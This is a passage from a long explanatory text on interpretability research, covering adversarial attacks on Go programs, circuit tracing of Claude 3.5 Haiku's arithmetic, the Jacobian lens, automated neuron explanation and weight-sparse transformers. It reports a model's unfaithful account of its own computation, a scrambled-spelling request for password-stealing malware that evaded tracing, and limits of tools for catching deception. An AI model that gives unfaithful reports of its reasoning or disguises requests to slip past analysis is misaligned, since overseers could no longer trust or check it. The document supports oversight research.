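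Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo that had trained to resist the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) later tested three kinds of defence. One defended program withstood the original attack, but an adversary given further training beat it with a slight variant of the old strategy. That extra training took 8% of the computing power used for the defence.

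This is discouraging because Go should be an easy case. The 2024 study notes that Go programs are far better than people on average, while many image and language systems struggle to surpass them. Go is also a contest, so making a program harder to exploit doesn't conflict with making it play well. And the researchers wanted only a program that avoids mistakes people could easily correct and that an adversary trained with little compute can't reliably beat, rather than perfect play.

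A network can represent king safety, or its equivalent in Go, and still misjudge a rare kind of position, so such errors don't show that the programs' apparent knowledge was an illusion. Probes might not reveal such an error. McGrath and colleagues tested theirs on positions from human games, which would contain few examples of a strategy that people don't use. The method for finding new concepts starts from the lines that AlphaZero's search ranks highest, so if the search misjudged a position, the method would treat the error as expertise.

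The evidence for the weakness is also much stronger than the evidence for the teaching. Results from four players and a few dozen puzzles make it plausible that people can learn from what a network has discovered. The attacking program's win rate of more than 97% leaves no real doubt that the Go programs had a serious flaw, and human experts confirmed the flaw by copying the attack. Those experts had also learned from a machine, since the attacking program found the strategy by searching for ways to win.

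Researchers found the flaw in KataGo by searching for ways to make it lose, without having to read its weights. Ordinary matches against strong opponents had not exposed it. An overseer can run the same kind of search on other systems, and any failure it finds is real. If it finds none, the system may be sound, or the search may have been too weak. For example, the defended Go program looked safe until someone trained the adversary a little longer.

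## Tracing one sum through a language model

Unlike a Go program, a language model can be asked why it did something and will answer in plain English. This would make oversight much easier if the answers were accurate. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, how it had added 36 and 59, and compared its answer with what happened inside the model.

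### Two paths to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59, without writing out any working. The researchers found that it had neither memorised the sum nor used the method schools teach, which is to add 6 and 9, write down 5, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1. They described the calculation in terms of features, which here are the units of a second, more readable network that imitates the model.

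1. Early features pick out the last digit and the approximate size of each number.
2. On one path, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92.
3. On another path, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5.
4. The two results together favour 95.

The estimate of 92 doesn't have to be exact, because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart. The nearest candidates are 85, 95 and 105, and any estimate between 90 and 100 is closest to 95. Neither path carries a 1. The rough path doesn't need to, because it estimates the sum of the full numbers, including their last digits.

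*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on methods, explains why the network needs features as specific as one for "6 plus 9". A feature adds up a contribution from each number and activates if the total is high enough. Suppose a single feature detected every pair that adds up to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 draw on the same four contributions, so at least one of them would also activate the feature, although their sums are 4 and 6. The network therefore has to detect particular pairs first and then group those with the same sum. In effect, it has memorised the addition table for single digits.

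### The model's own account

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They also traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation and found that it used the same features as before. The reply describes a valid way to add 36 and 59, but not the way the model did it, so it is not a faithful explanation.

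Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the model's explanation and its method to a lack of insight, meaning that the model can add but has no access to how it does so. The explanation isn't necessarily a lie, since lying would require the model to represent its real method and write something else in order to mislead. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests a cause. The model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, which describe carrying. It has to learn to add "in its head" without such guidance, by whatever method training produces, so nothing forces the explanation to match the method.

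This is plausible, but the tracing doesn't confirm it. The researchers' graph shows how the model produced the answer, 95, but they didn't trace how it produced its explanation about carrying.

The mismatch is harmless if someone only wants the sum, but it matters if they use the explanation to predict the model's mistakes. A person who adds by carrying can get an answer that is ten too low by forgetting the carry, but only in sums that have one. If the model works as the researchers describe, a poor estimate could make it wrong by ten even on 42 + 51, where there is nothing to carry.

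### How the tracing works

The team kept the transformer's attention heads, replaced its layers of neurons with components that are easier to interpret, and then traced a single prompt through the modified model.

1. They trained a network called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of reconstructing activations it predicts the output of a layer of neurons from that layer's input. Each of its features can contribute to the output of later layers as well. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
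2. They ran the replacement on one prompt and added an error term wherever its output differed from the original's. They copied the original's attention patterns and treated them as fixed.
3. They drew a graph that links the prompt, the active features and the error terms to the possible outputs. One feature's influence on another is its activation multiplied by the weight between them, so an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 give an influence of 0.6. The influences that arrive at a feature add up to its total input.
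4. They pruned the graph, because even a short prompt can produce millions of links. An algorithm kept the parts with the most direct or indirect influence on the output. This typically removed nine-tenths of the nodes and cost about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explained.
5. They read examples of text that activated the remaining features, gave each feature a label, and grouped similar ones by hand.
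6. They suppressed groups of features in the original model and checked whether the effects matched the graph.

After step 2, the replacement's output is identical to the original's only because the error terms make up the difference. The match is therefore no evidence that the two networks work in the same way, which is why the last step matters.

For 36 + 59, the researchers suppressed each group by setting it to the negative of its normal value, which is stronger than switching it off.

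| Suppressed features | Effect |
|---|---|
| A number ends in 6 | The answer changes to 98 |
| A number ends in 9 | The answer changes to 91 |
| The rough size of either number | The rough path weakens, but the last-digit path does not |
| 6 plus 9 | The model's guesses spread over a range of about 5 |

The first result, 98, is what one would expect if both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, the second should have been 92, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers. The table gives good evidence that the model has two largely separate paths, and weaker evidence about exactly how each one works.

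The tests were also somewhat lenient. The researchers usually suppressed several features together, tried different layers, and reported the layer with the largest effect. They kept the attention patterns fixed, so they would have missed any effect that depends on a change in attention.

### Capitals and rhymes

The same method gave clear results on some other tasks. When the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas become active before it produces the answer, "Austin". The researchers replaced them with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut as well as reasoning in two steps. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel paths in almost every prompt they studied.

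The researchers were surprised to find that the model sometimes plans rhymes in advance, because they had expected it to select a rhyme only at the end of the line. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model had features for "rabbit" and "habit" active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". In 25 other poems, they inserted features for a chosen word, and the line ended in that word 70% of the time. However, they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the replacement may lack features for some of the words.

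Unlike a linear probe, tracing revealed the planning to researchers who expected the opposite, which is a real advantage for an overseer.

### How much the graphs explain

These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. According to Anthropic, analyzing a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort.

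The replacement is also a rough copy. Its reconstruction error for Claude 3.5 Haiku was 21.7%. The researchers also trained transcoders on a much smaller model with 18 layers, and without error terms, the best of them predicted the same next word as that model in half of the test cases. The test was fairly hard because it used only words that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, but half is still a low score for a stand-in. Errors also grow from layer to layer. When the researchers made the same change in a model and in its replacement, the effects were similar one layer later but increasingly different after that.

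The method itself causes some omissions, because the graphs take attention patterns as given and so don't show why the model used information from one part of the text rather than another. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally, and later the word "Aunt" appears again. The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that the model used that word because it had followed "Aunt". Similarly, on a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph linked the answer "B" to features marking B as correct, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

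The graphs also include only active features, although a feature's inactivity can be the important part. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model made up an answer would require knowing what had suppressed the "can't answer" features, but those features would not appear in the graph.

Error terms are the most worrying gap for oversight. In one test, the researchers disguised a request for password-stealing software by scrambling its spelling and capitals. The model refused, but almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was error, so they couldn't trace what caused the refusal. The transcoder was trained on ordinary text and probably copied the model poorly on text this unusual. People who try to misuse a model often write unusual prompts, so the method may work worst on some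 of the cases an overseer most needs to understand.

### One sum and the general rule

A graph for 36 + 59 covers only that sum. To find a more general rule, Ameisen and colleagues ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active on a 100 × 100 grid. A feature for sums of a certain size appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for last digits appears as a regular pattern of dots.

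The researchers also looked at the weights between features, which don't depend on the prompt. Most of these weights are hard to interpret. Because millions of features share the same space, two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together, in which case the weight has no effect. When the researchers kept only features that were active on at least ten of the sums, most connections made sense and came much closer to a general rule than a single graph does. For example, features for sums ending in 5 received input from "6 plus 9" and "7 plus 8" features.

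Ameisen and colleagues discuss two other studies of arithmetic in language models that support parts of this account. Nikankin and colleagues had already found a similar "bag of heuristics" by studying neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models represent numbers partly by size and partly by their remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. That resembles the clock method from the small networks trained on modular addition, and Ameisen and colleagues think their own features are essentially a version of it. But some of their features, such as one for numbers that start with 95, don't correspond to any wave.

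Even a complete rule for two-digit sums would leave out much of what these features do. The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in lists of academic references. In one case, the model was predicting the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. They don't know how the model recognises that a reference calls for addition.

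Addition was also unusually easy to check. The researchers mistook the "6 plus 9" feature for one that detects sums ending in 5 when they looked only at examples of text, and they found the error by using the grid. No such grid exists for features that concern, say, refusing a request, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that labels for such features are much less accurate.

### Open tools and repeat studies

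Outsiders can't repeat the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because Anthropic hasn't published the model's weights, but they can test the method on other models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a free library that draws these graphs for popular models with public weights. According to PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, users can also set features to any value and see how the output changes, so they can run the same kind of check as the original team.

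Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied the method to a mechanism that researchers already understood, so the results could be checked against a known answer. Neuronpedia hosts further replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

Anthropic's *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns in terms of pairs of interacting features and adds this information to the graphs. This addresses the gap in the "Aunt Sally" example but doesn't remove the error terms.

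### Representations a model can put into words

The mismatch over 36 + 59 raises the question of which parts of a model's processing it can report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied this in newer Claude models with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations affects the words that the model produces then or later, and averaged this over a thousand prompts:

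- *J* = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)
- word scores = *W* × *J* × (current activations)

*W* is the table the model itself uses to turn final activations into word scores. The result is a ranked list of words that the current activations tend to make the model say at some point, even if it isn't about to say them.

Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the expression (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. In the lens, 21 reached the top of the list about 71% of the way through the layers, followed by 42 and then 49. The model wrote only 49, yet the intermediate results appeared in the order a person would calculate them. The lens doesn't show how the model got from 4 and 17 to 21, the kind of step the earlier tracing examined.

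The researchers also changed these representations. When they prompted the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the lens. They swapped it for "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in two larger models.

A further test split a concept's representation into the part the lens captures and the rest. The captured part accounted for only 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as expected on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the rest did so on 28%, and on 6% when the researchers stopped the change from spreading to the captured part. This is good evidence that the lens picks out something the model uses for this kind of reasoning.

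The experiment most relevant to the mismatch tested how Claude Sonnet 4.5 breaks lines. The model can continue a text whose lines all have about the same width, which requires some measure of how many characters a line has. While it did this, no counts appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties had no effect on where the line ended. When the model was asked for the length of a line, counts did appear. It answered 46, and the same swap changed the answer to 65. The model can therefore use information without having it in the form it uses for reports. Something similar could explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku could add by one method and describe another, though the line-break experiment used a different model and task.

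### Objections to the workspace account

Gurnee and colleagues use the term "global workspace" for the set of representations that the lens finds. The term comes from a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes selected information available to many processes at once. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces responses from invited experts, including *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop the theory. They discussed Gurnee and colleagues' work with one of its authors while it was in progress, and some of their questions led to changes in it, so their commentary isn't an entirely separate check.

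The comparison with the brain is loose. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer has no clear equivalent of the brain's specialised input processors or of the loops that send information back to them. They take no position on whether models have experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the results don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

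A more basic objection is that the lens selects representations by their effect on words, so we should expect these representations to affect what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this. The objection applies less to the results on two-step questions, because the model never outputs "spider".

They distinguish flexible reasoning, which depends on these representations, from automatic processing, which doesn't. This distinction is also hard to test, because they can't predict which kind a new task will involve. They also suggest that "automatic" could be defined as not needing these representations, which would make the claim that automatic tasks don't need them true by definition.

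The lens can list only single words or parts of words, so a list that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. Some lists make no sense to the researchers. Swaps of number words often failed, either because the model handles small numbers outside the workspace or because the lens doesn't capture how the model represents them. Someone using the lens to look for deception would face the same uncertainty. Finding "trick" in a list would be a reason to investigate, but its absence would not show that the model had no plan to deceive.

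## How understanding changes as networks grow

Larger networks are harder to understand in some ways. Researchers needed a few hours to trace how a small commercial language model handled one short prompt, and the largest models are far bigger. But the overall evidence is more mixed than this difference in size suggests.

### Counting weights and pairs

Reading a trillion weights at one per second would take about 31,700 years. Even that wouldn't be enough, because the effect of one weight can depend on another. In the pancake recipe, whether 220 °C was too hot depended on the cooking time. A set of *n* quantities has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might interact like this. Each quantity can pair with *n* − 1 others, and halving the total avoids counting every pair twice.

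| Quantities | Possible pairs | Time to check one pair per second |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 15 seconds |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 6 days |
| 1 billion | about 5 × 10¹⁷ | about 16 billion years |

The last figure is longer than the age of the universe, and it leaves out interactions among three or more quantities.

Nobody can understand a large network by inspecting its weights one or two at a time, but the network may still be understandable if its weights follow a pattern. Suppose a model estimates the average temperature of a country from a million weather stations. It has a million weights and about 500 billion pairs of weights, but every weight is one millionth, so one sentence describes them all. In a less trivial case, the network that learned addition modulo 113 has roughly 226,000 weights, which form about 25 billion pairs, yet Nanda and colleagues described most of what it does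 with five frequencies and two identities from school trigonometry.

A description of a network might have to be as long as its list of weights, but it may be much shorter. Researchers have to measure how much shorter it is for large networks.

### Guessing what a unit responds to

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, measured how well people understand single units in image networks of different sizes. In most of these networks, a unit is a set of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of the image. They had some reason to expect larger networks to be easier to understand, since a network with more units might not need to store several features in one unit.

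The researchers compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. They picked 84 units at random from each network to test.

1. A participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very little.
2. The participant then saw two new images, one from each extreme, and chose the one that activated the unit more.
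3. The unit's score was the share of correct choices, so guessing would give 50%.

Around 30 people judged each unit, and more than 1,900 took part overall. When the examples were real photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time, with little difference between networks. A guess had a 50% chance of being right, so if people guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it about 60% of the time. People did no better on networks with more weights or more training images, and they did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. The networks' accuracy at classifying images varied much more, from about 60% to 85%, so networks had become better at their task without their units becoming easier to interpret.

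The 80% figure also overstates how well people understood the units. The two new images came from the extremes of the whole image collection, which made the choice as easy as possible. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the test with slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply, and it fell almost to chance when the examples were computer-generated instead of photographs. The participants had learned what activates a unit most, but this told them little about its response to other images. An overseer would need to understand those responses too, because few of the images a network processes in use are so extreme.

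These results don't support the claim that each part of a network gets harder to understand as the network grows. They cover a narrow range, since the largest network had only 13 times as many weights as the smallest. But if a larger network has more units and each takes the same effort to understand, a fixed amount of effort covers a smaller share of the network. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

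### Language models that explain neurons

The effort this work takes is a good reason to automate it. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain neurons in older language models.

1. GPT-4 received passages of text, along with a neuron's activation on each word, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
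2. A language model that had the explanation but not the activations predicted how active the neuron would be on each word.
3. The score measured how closely the predicted activations followed the real ones, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for no relation.

The following made-up example uses a simple correlation as the score.

| Word | Real activation | Predicted from "rain and storms" | Predicted from "days of the week" |
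|---|---|---|---|
| heavy | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| rain | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| fell | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| **Correlation** | | **0.95** | **−0.32** |

In 2023, the vast majority of explanations scored badly, and GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, according to OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a summary of work in this area, reports that scores fell sharply as the model being explained grew. Using a larger model to write the explanations raised scores only slowly.

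A low score has several possible causes, so this may not be direct evidence that understanding falls with size. The neuron may have no short description, GPT-4 may have missed a good one, or the predicting model may have misapplied GPT-4's description. OpenAI suggested that later layers might be harder to explain. If so, the cause could be the number of steps between the input and the neuron rather than the number of weights.

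The choice of what to explain also matters. In a further experiment that Bau Lab describes, the researchers searched one layer's activations for directions that were easy to explain. These directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The search selected for high scores, so this doesn't show that the network uses those directions. But both averages come from the same layer, so size can't account for the difference.

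*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) later used language models to explain millions of sparse autoencoder latents, rather than neurons, across several models. Nick Cammarata, who had the initial idea for the 2023 project, could interpret far more of GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2026 than in 2023. His standard may have become looser, but the network hasn't changed, so any real improvement comes from better tools. The poor scores of 2023 are therefore weak evidence about what people can understand today.

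### Checking the automatic explanations

Automation also makes errors harder to notice. If one language model writes an explanation and a similar one scores it, both may make the same mistake. A good score can also be uninformative. On such a test, autoencoders with some weights frozen at or near random values did nearly as well as normal ones.

A score also depends on which texts are used. If they are only the passages that activate a neuron most, an explanation that scores well may fail on other passages, as people's guesses did with less extreme images. Bau Lab's scores for the easily explained directions come from a mix of top and random passages, which is a better test.

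A stronger check is to change something and see whether the explanation still predicts the result. Bau Lab describes MAIA, an AI agent that extends automatic explanation beyond text and can run its own experiments. To test whether a unit detects bow ties, for example, it can edit the bow tie out of a picture and see whether the unit's activation drops.

People would also struggle to use all the explanations. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 33.5 million latents. Reading all their explanations, at one every ten seconds, day and night, would take more than ten years. In practice, an overseer would have to search the explanations for words such as "deception". If even 1% of the explanations were wrong, 335,000 latents would be mislabeled, and a search would miss any relevant latent with a misleading explanation.

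### One skill in a 70-billion-weight model

A description of a neuron doesn't show how the network uses that neuron. Researchers had developed methods for finding circuits in small language models. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether these methods still worked on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights.

Researchers studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, particularly how it gets from the right answer to the letter next to it. Smaller versions of the model can't do this. On a standard set of four-option questions, models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights chose the right letter 25% and 26% of the time, about what guessing would give, while the largest chose it 68% of the time. The 7-billion-weight model did slightly better, at 32%, when the researchers scored it on the text of the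 answers instead of the letters. It seems to have had some of the knowledge but not the ability to match an answer to its letter.

The analysis began with a search for the parts responsible.

1. Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and a layer of neurons, which makes 5,200 parts. For each part, the researchers calculated how much its output directly raised the score of the correct letter compared with the other three.
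2. They ranked the parts. The top 45 accounted for 80% of the total positive effect.
3. They ran the model on one question but replaced the outputs of these 45 parts with outputs from another question. The model then mostly gave the letter that was correct for the other question.

The researchers found a small set of parts that mattered, despite the model's size. However, 13 of the 45 parts were entire layers of neurons, and they didn't examine the individual neurons in those layers.

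Explaining what the parts represent was harder. Some attention heads focus on the correct letter and copy it to the output. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that these heads use a general representation of position in a list, such as "second item". To test this, they built a simplified version of the heads from ordinary questions and checked whether it still worked when they changed the format.

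| Change to the question | Result |
|---|---|
| Different punctuation between the options, or no introductory sentence | The simplified heads worked about as well as before |
| Random letters, such as O, E, B and P, in place of A to D | They recovered only a third to a half of the effect |
| Numbers 1 to 4 in place of letters | Chinchilla itself did badly, and these heads seemed not to help |

The heads therefore represent something between "second item" and "the letter B". The researchers wrote a short program to describe the heads, but warned that its variable names are only roughly right. They expected the mismatch to matter for unusual inputs, such as options labelled 1, 2, C and D. A more accurate description would have to use the underlying arithmetic and would be harder to follow.

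In Creel's terms, the researchers knew where the calculation happened but only partly which algorithm it followed. The explanation of modular addition was more complete, since it covered every possible input. This difference can't be put down to size alone, because multiple-choice questions are also a messier task than modular addition. The smaller Chinchilla models lack the skill to answer them, so nobody could run the same analysis on those models for comparison.

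### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

An ideal explanation of a skill would include exactly the parts of the network that the skill needs. Finding this minimal circuit by trying every combination is hopeless, because there are roughly 10¹¹¹ ways to choose 45 parts from Chinchilla's 5,200, and nobody knows in advance that the right number is 45.

Lieberum and colleagues avoided this by scoring the parts separately. This takes only 5,200 calculations, but it can go wrong when parts back each other up. Suppose a skill works as long as either part A or part B works. Removing either one alone does nothing, so each seems unnecessary when tested alone, but removing both destroys the skill. Some cells of Thompson's circuit behaved like this, and Lieberum and colleagues suspected that backup parts had distorted some of their own results. Testing every pair of parts in Chinchilla would take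 about 13.5 million tests and would still miss a group of three parts that can stand in for each other.

A better method might avoid this, but only within limits. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied the problem of finding circuits in simple layered networks and proved that many versions of it are intractable, meaning that no method can solve them quickly for every network unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. Some versions are intractable even when the circuit only has to be close to the smallest.

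Such proofs concern the worst case: they show that any fast method would fail on some networks, but not that it would fail on the networks people train. Finding the shortest delivery route through many towns is also intractable in the worst case, yet software regularly finds excellent routes because real maps are easier than that. Trained networks may be easier too, especially if training favours simple solutions. An overseer also rarely needs the smallest circuit, since one with a few unnecessary parts can still show where a decision came from.

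The proofs rule out a fast tool that is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in any network. If a search finds no small circuit, one may still exist. Even a small circuit may be hard to interpret, as the work on Chinchilla shows.

### Training as a complex system

Another argument for lasting opacity is about training rather than the finished network. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, distinguish two kinds of opacity. Prediction opacity means not knowing which patterns in the world a trained network has encoded. Learning opacity means not understanding how its weights developed during training. They argue that training is a complex dynamical system, like the weather or an ecosystem, and that three properties of such systems make learning opaque.

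The first is sensitivity to the starting point. Stein and Raidl illustrate it with a formula for population growth, in which each value *x* is followed by 4*x*(1 − *x*). Starting from 0.51 gives a tenth value of about 0.53, while starting from 0.52 gives about 0.996. For a network, they argue, the rule for choosing the random starting weights is what matters. In one study they cite, a network learned with one such rule but not with another that differed in a single parameter. Developers have few principles for predicting which rule will work, so they often have to guess.

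Training also involves feedback, because the slope for each weight depends on the current values of the others, and changing that weight alters their slopes in turn. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, *u* and *v*, and that the input is 1 and the correct output is 6. When *u* is 1 and *v* is 2, the slope for *u* is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. If *v* rises to 3 while *u* stays at 1, the slope for *u* becomes 2 × (3 − 6) × 3 = −18. With billions of weights, researchers have no usable formula for the whole course of training, so they have to run experiments and generalise from the results. Other researchers have failed to reproduce some of those results.

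Finally, training depends on its context, which for a network is the data and its order. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment in which a change to one training image altered a network's answers on 16 of 30 test images. The change was too small for people to see, so nobody could have expected this effect from looking at the two versions of the image.

Removing these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn, so Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible. Their argument about feedback and context is convincing, but their argument about sensitivity is weaker than the population formula suggests. The studies they rely on changed the rule for drawing the starting weights, a bigger change than moving from 0.51 to 0.52. When researchers kept the rule and changed only the random draw, the results were often broadly similar, with differences in detail. Nanda and colleagues'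 five networks used the same method of adding with different frequencies, and two training runs of AlphaZero learned mostly the same concepts at about the same times.

People can know what a network computes without knowing how it learned to. Nanda and colleagues worked out how their network adds, but nobody fully understands why training produced that method. The reverse is also possible, as with the pancake cook, who has a complete record of every change and the reason for keeping it but doesn't know why the recipe works.

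Stein and Raidl treat the two kinds of opacity separately for most of their article, suggesting only that progress on learning would probably help with prediction. Yet they conclude that efforts to reduce opacity, except by building interpretable systems from the start, "might be a pipe dream." Their argument doesn't establish this for finished networks. The three properties also don't explain why large networks would be harder to understand than small ones, since even the 324-weight tic-tac-toe player would have them.

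Learning opacity matters most when developers repair a network. They usually correct a fault by training the network further or retraining it, and if they can't predict what the new data will do, they have to examine the result from scratch each time.

### Would labelled diagrams be easier to read?

Wentworth (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that building AI from explicit rules or probabilities instead of neural networks would not make it easier to interpret. His example is a diagram of causes in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram looks easy to understand, but the mathematics doesn't use the words. The same calculations could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect a person's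 sleep, and how sleep affects their productivity. The model would still work if random strings replaced the words, but nobody could tell what it was about.

Wentworth takes interpretability to mean finding out what the parts of a model correspond to in the world. Someone can label part of a diagram "tree", but checking that this part reliably represents trees is as hard as checking a neuron. He thinks a label can hide people's ignorance, which is at least obvious when a network has no labels. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) similarly questions the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not.

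Although there is good reason not to trust labels, some come with a definition. In the old version of Stockfish, code calculates "mobility" from the position on the board, so anyone who can program can check what the term means. Programmers could write that code because they knew how to calculate mobility. Nobody has written a comparable definition of a tree in a photograph, which is a large part of why people train networks for such tasks. Readable alternatives to neural networks therefore have an advantage, but mostly on problems that people can already specify.

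A commenter on Wentworth's post objects that its title is too strong, because the two kinds of model may need different numbers of parts for the same task. If a probabilistic model needs five unlabelled numbers and a network needs 5,000, the probabilistic model is clearly easier to understand. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is readable, so the difference hardly matters. Correct labels would not be enough at that scale either, because a diagram with a billion labelled parts would still have up to 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs that might interact.

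### The defence of giant matrices

Critics of deep learning sometimes describe networks as "giant inscrutable matrices", meaning huge tables of numbers that people can't interpret. The blog post *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (1a3orn, 2023) replies that there is probably no better option. Every generally intelligent system that we know of, including animal brains, consists of a huge number of simple connected units. Matrices are fairly convenient to study compared with other systems of this kind. They are digital files that anyone can copy, their calculations happen in a fixed order, and researchers can read every weight. Biological neurons fire at irregular times, and measuring the strength of even one connection can be a major task.

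1a3orn also argues that most of the difficulty comes from what the networks learn. People write about almost everything, real or imagined, so any system that predicts text as well as GPT-4 has to represent a huge amount and would be hard to read in any form. 1a3orn compares critics to an astronomer in 1600 who despairs of Tycho Brahe's enormous tables of observations, which later helped Kepler discover the laws of planetary motion.

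This explains why a language model must be complicated, but it only partly explains why one is hard to read. Modular addition is a very simple task, yet explaining the network that learned it took a lot of manual work. The difficulty came from how the network stored and carried out its method, not from the task itself. The comparison with Kepler assumes that there are short laws to find, which was true of planets but may not be true of a language model.

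### Are larger networks tidier?

Growth might make networks easier to interpret if fewer features have to share each neuron, but that depends on how many new features the larger network learns. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and 5,000 features, or five features per neuron. Doubling the neurons would lower the ratio to 2.5 if the number of features stayed the same, but the ratio would still be five if the larger layer learned 10,000 features. Larger models do learn things that smaller ones don't, such as how to match multiple-choice answers to their letters.

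The evidence is mixed on whether networks become easier to understand as they grow. Zimmermann and colleagues found no improvement in image networks, and OpenAI's 2023 scores fell as language models grew. Cammarata's 2026 estimate of the readable share was larger for Qwen3-32B than for the much smaller GPT-2 XL, which suggests the opposite. However, the two models also differ in age and training, and he counted neuron poles in one and whole neurons in the other. A fairer test would train one design at several sizes on the same data, then apply today's tools and the same definition of a meaning to each.

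A larger network could also have a smaller share of neurons with no clear meaning and still leave an overseer with more of them to worry about. If 30% of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons are unclear in this way, that is about 92,000. A network with ten times as many neurons, only 10% of them unclear, would have about 307,000.

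## Networks trained to be readable

Researchers usually train a network first and try to read it afterwards. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) points out that developers design the rules of training. They could therefore change those rules to favour networks that people can read. If this works, networks are hard to read partly because of what people chose to score, and not only because they are trained by scoring.

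### Forcing most weights to zero

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small transformers trained at OpenAI with most of their weights set to zero. A weight of zero means no connection. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to every channel of the residual stream. When connections are scarce, spreading one concept over many neurons uses up connections that the network needs elsewhere.

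Each training step works as follows.

1. Gradient descent updates the weights as usual.
2. In each table of weights, the training code keeps the largest ones, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. If it may keep two of 0.9, −0.1, 0.05 and −1.2, it keeps 0.9 and −1.2.
3. The next step starts from the result. A weight of zero can come back if an update makes it large enough.

The code keeps every weight at first and then gradually fewer, typically reaching its target number halfway through training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remains. The researchers also limited how many activations could be nonzero. They gave the network a separate, complete table of which token tends to follow which, so that the few remaining weights didn't have to store that information.

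### Twenty small coding tasks

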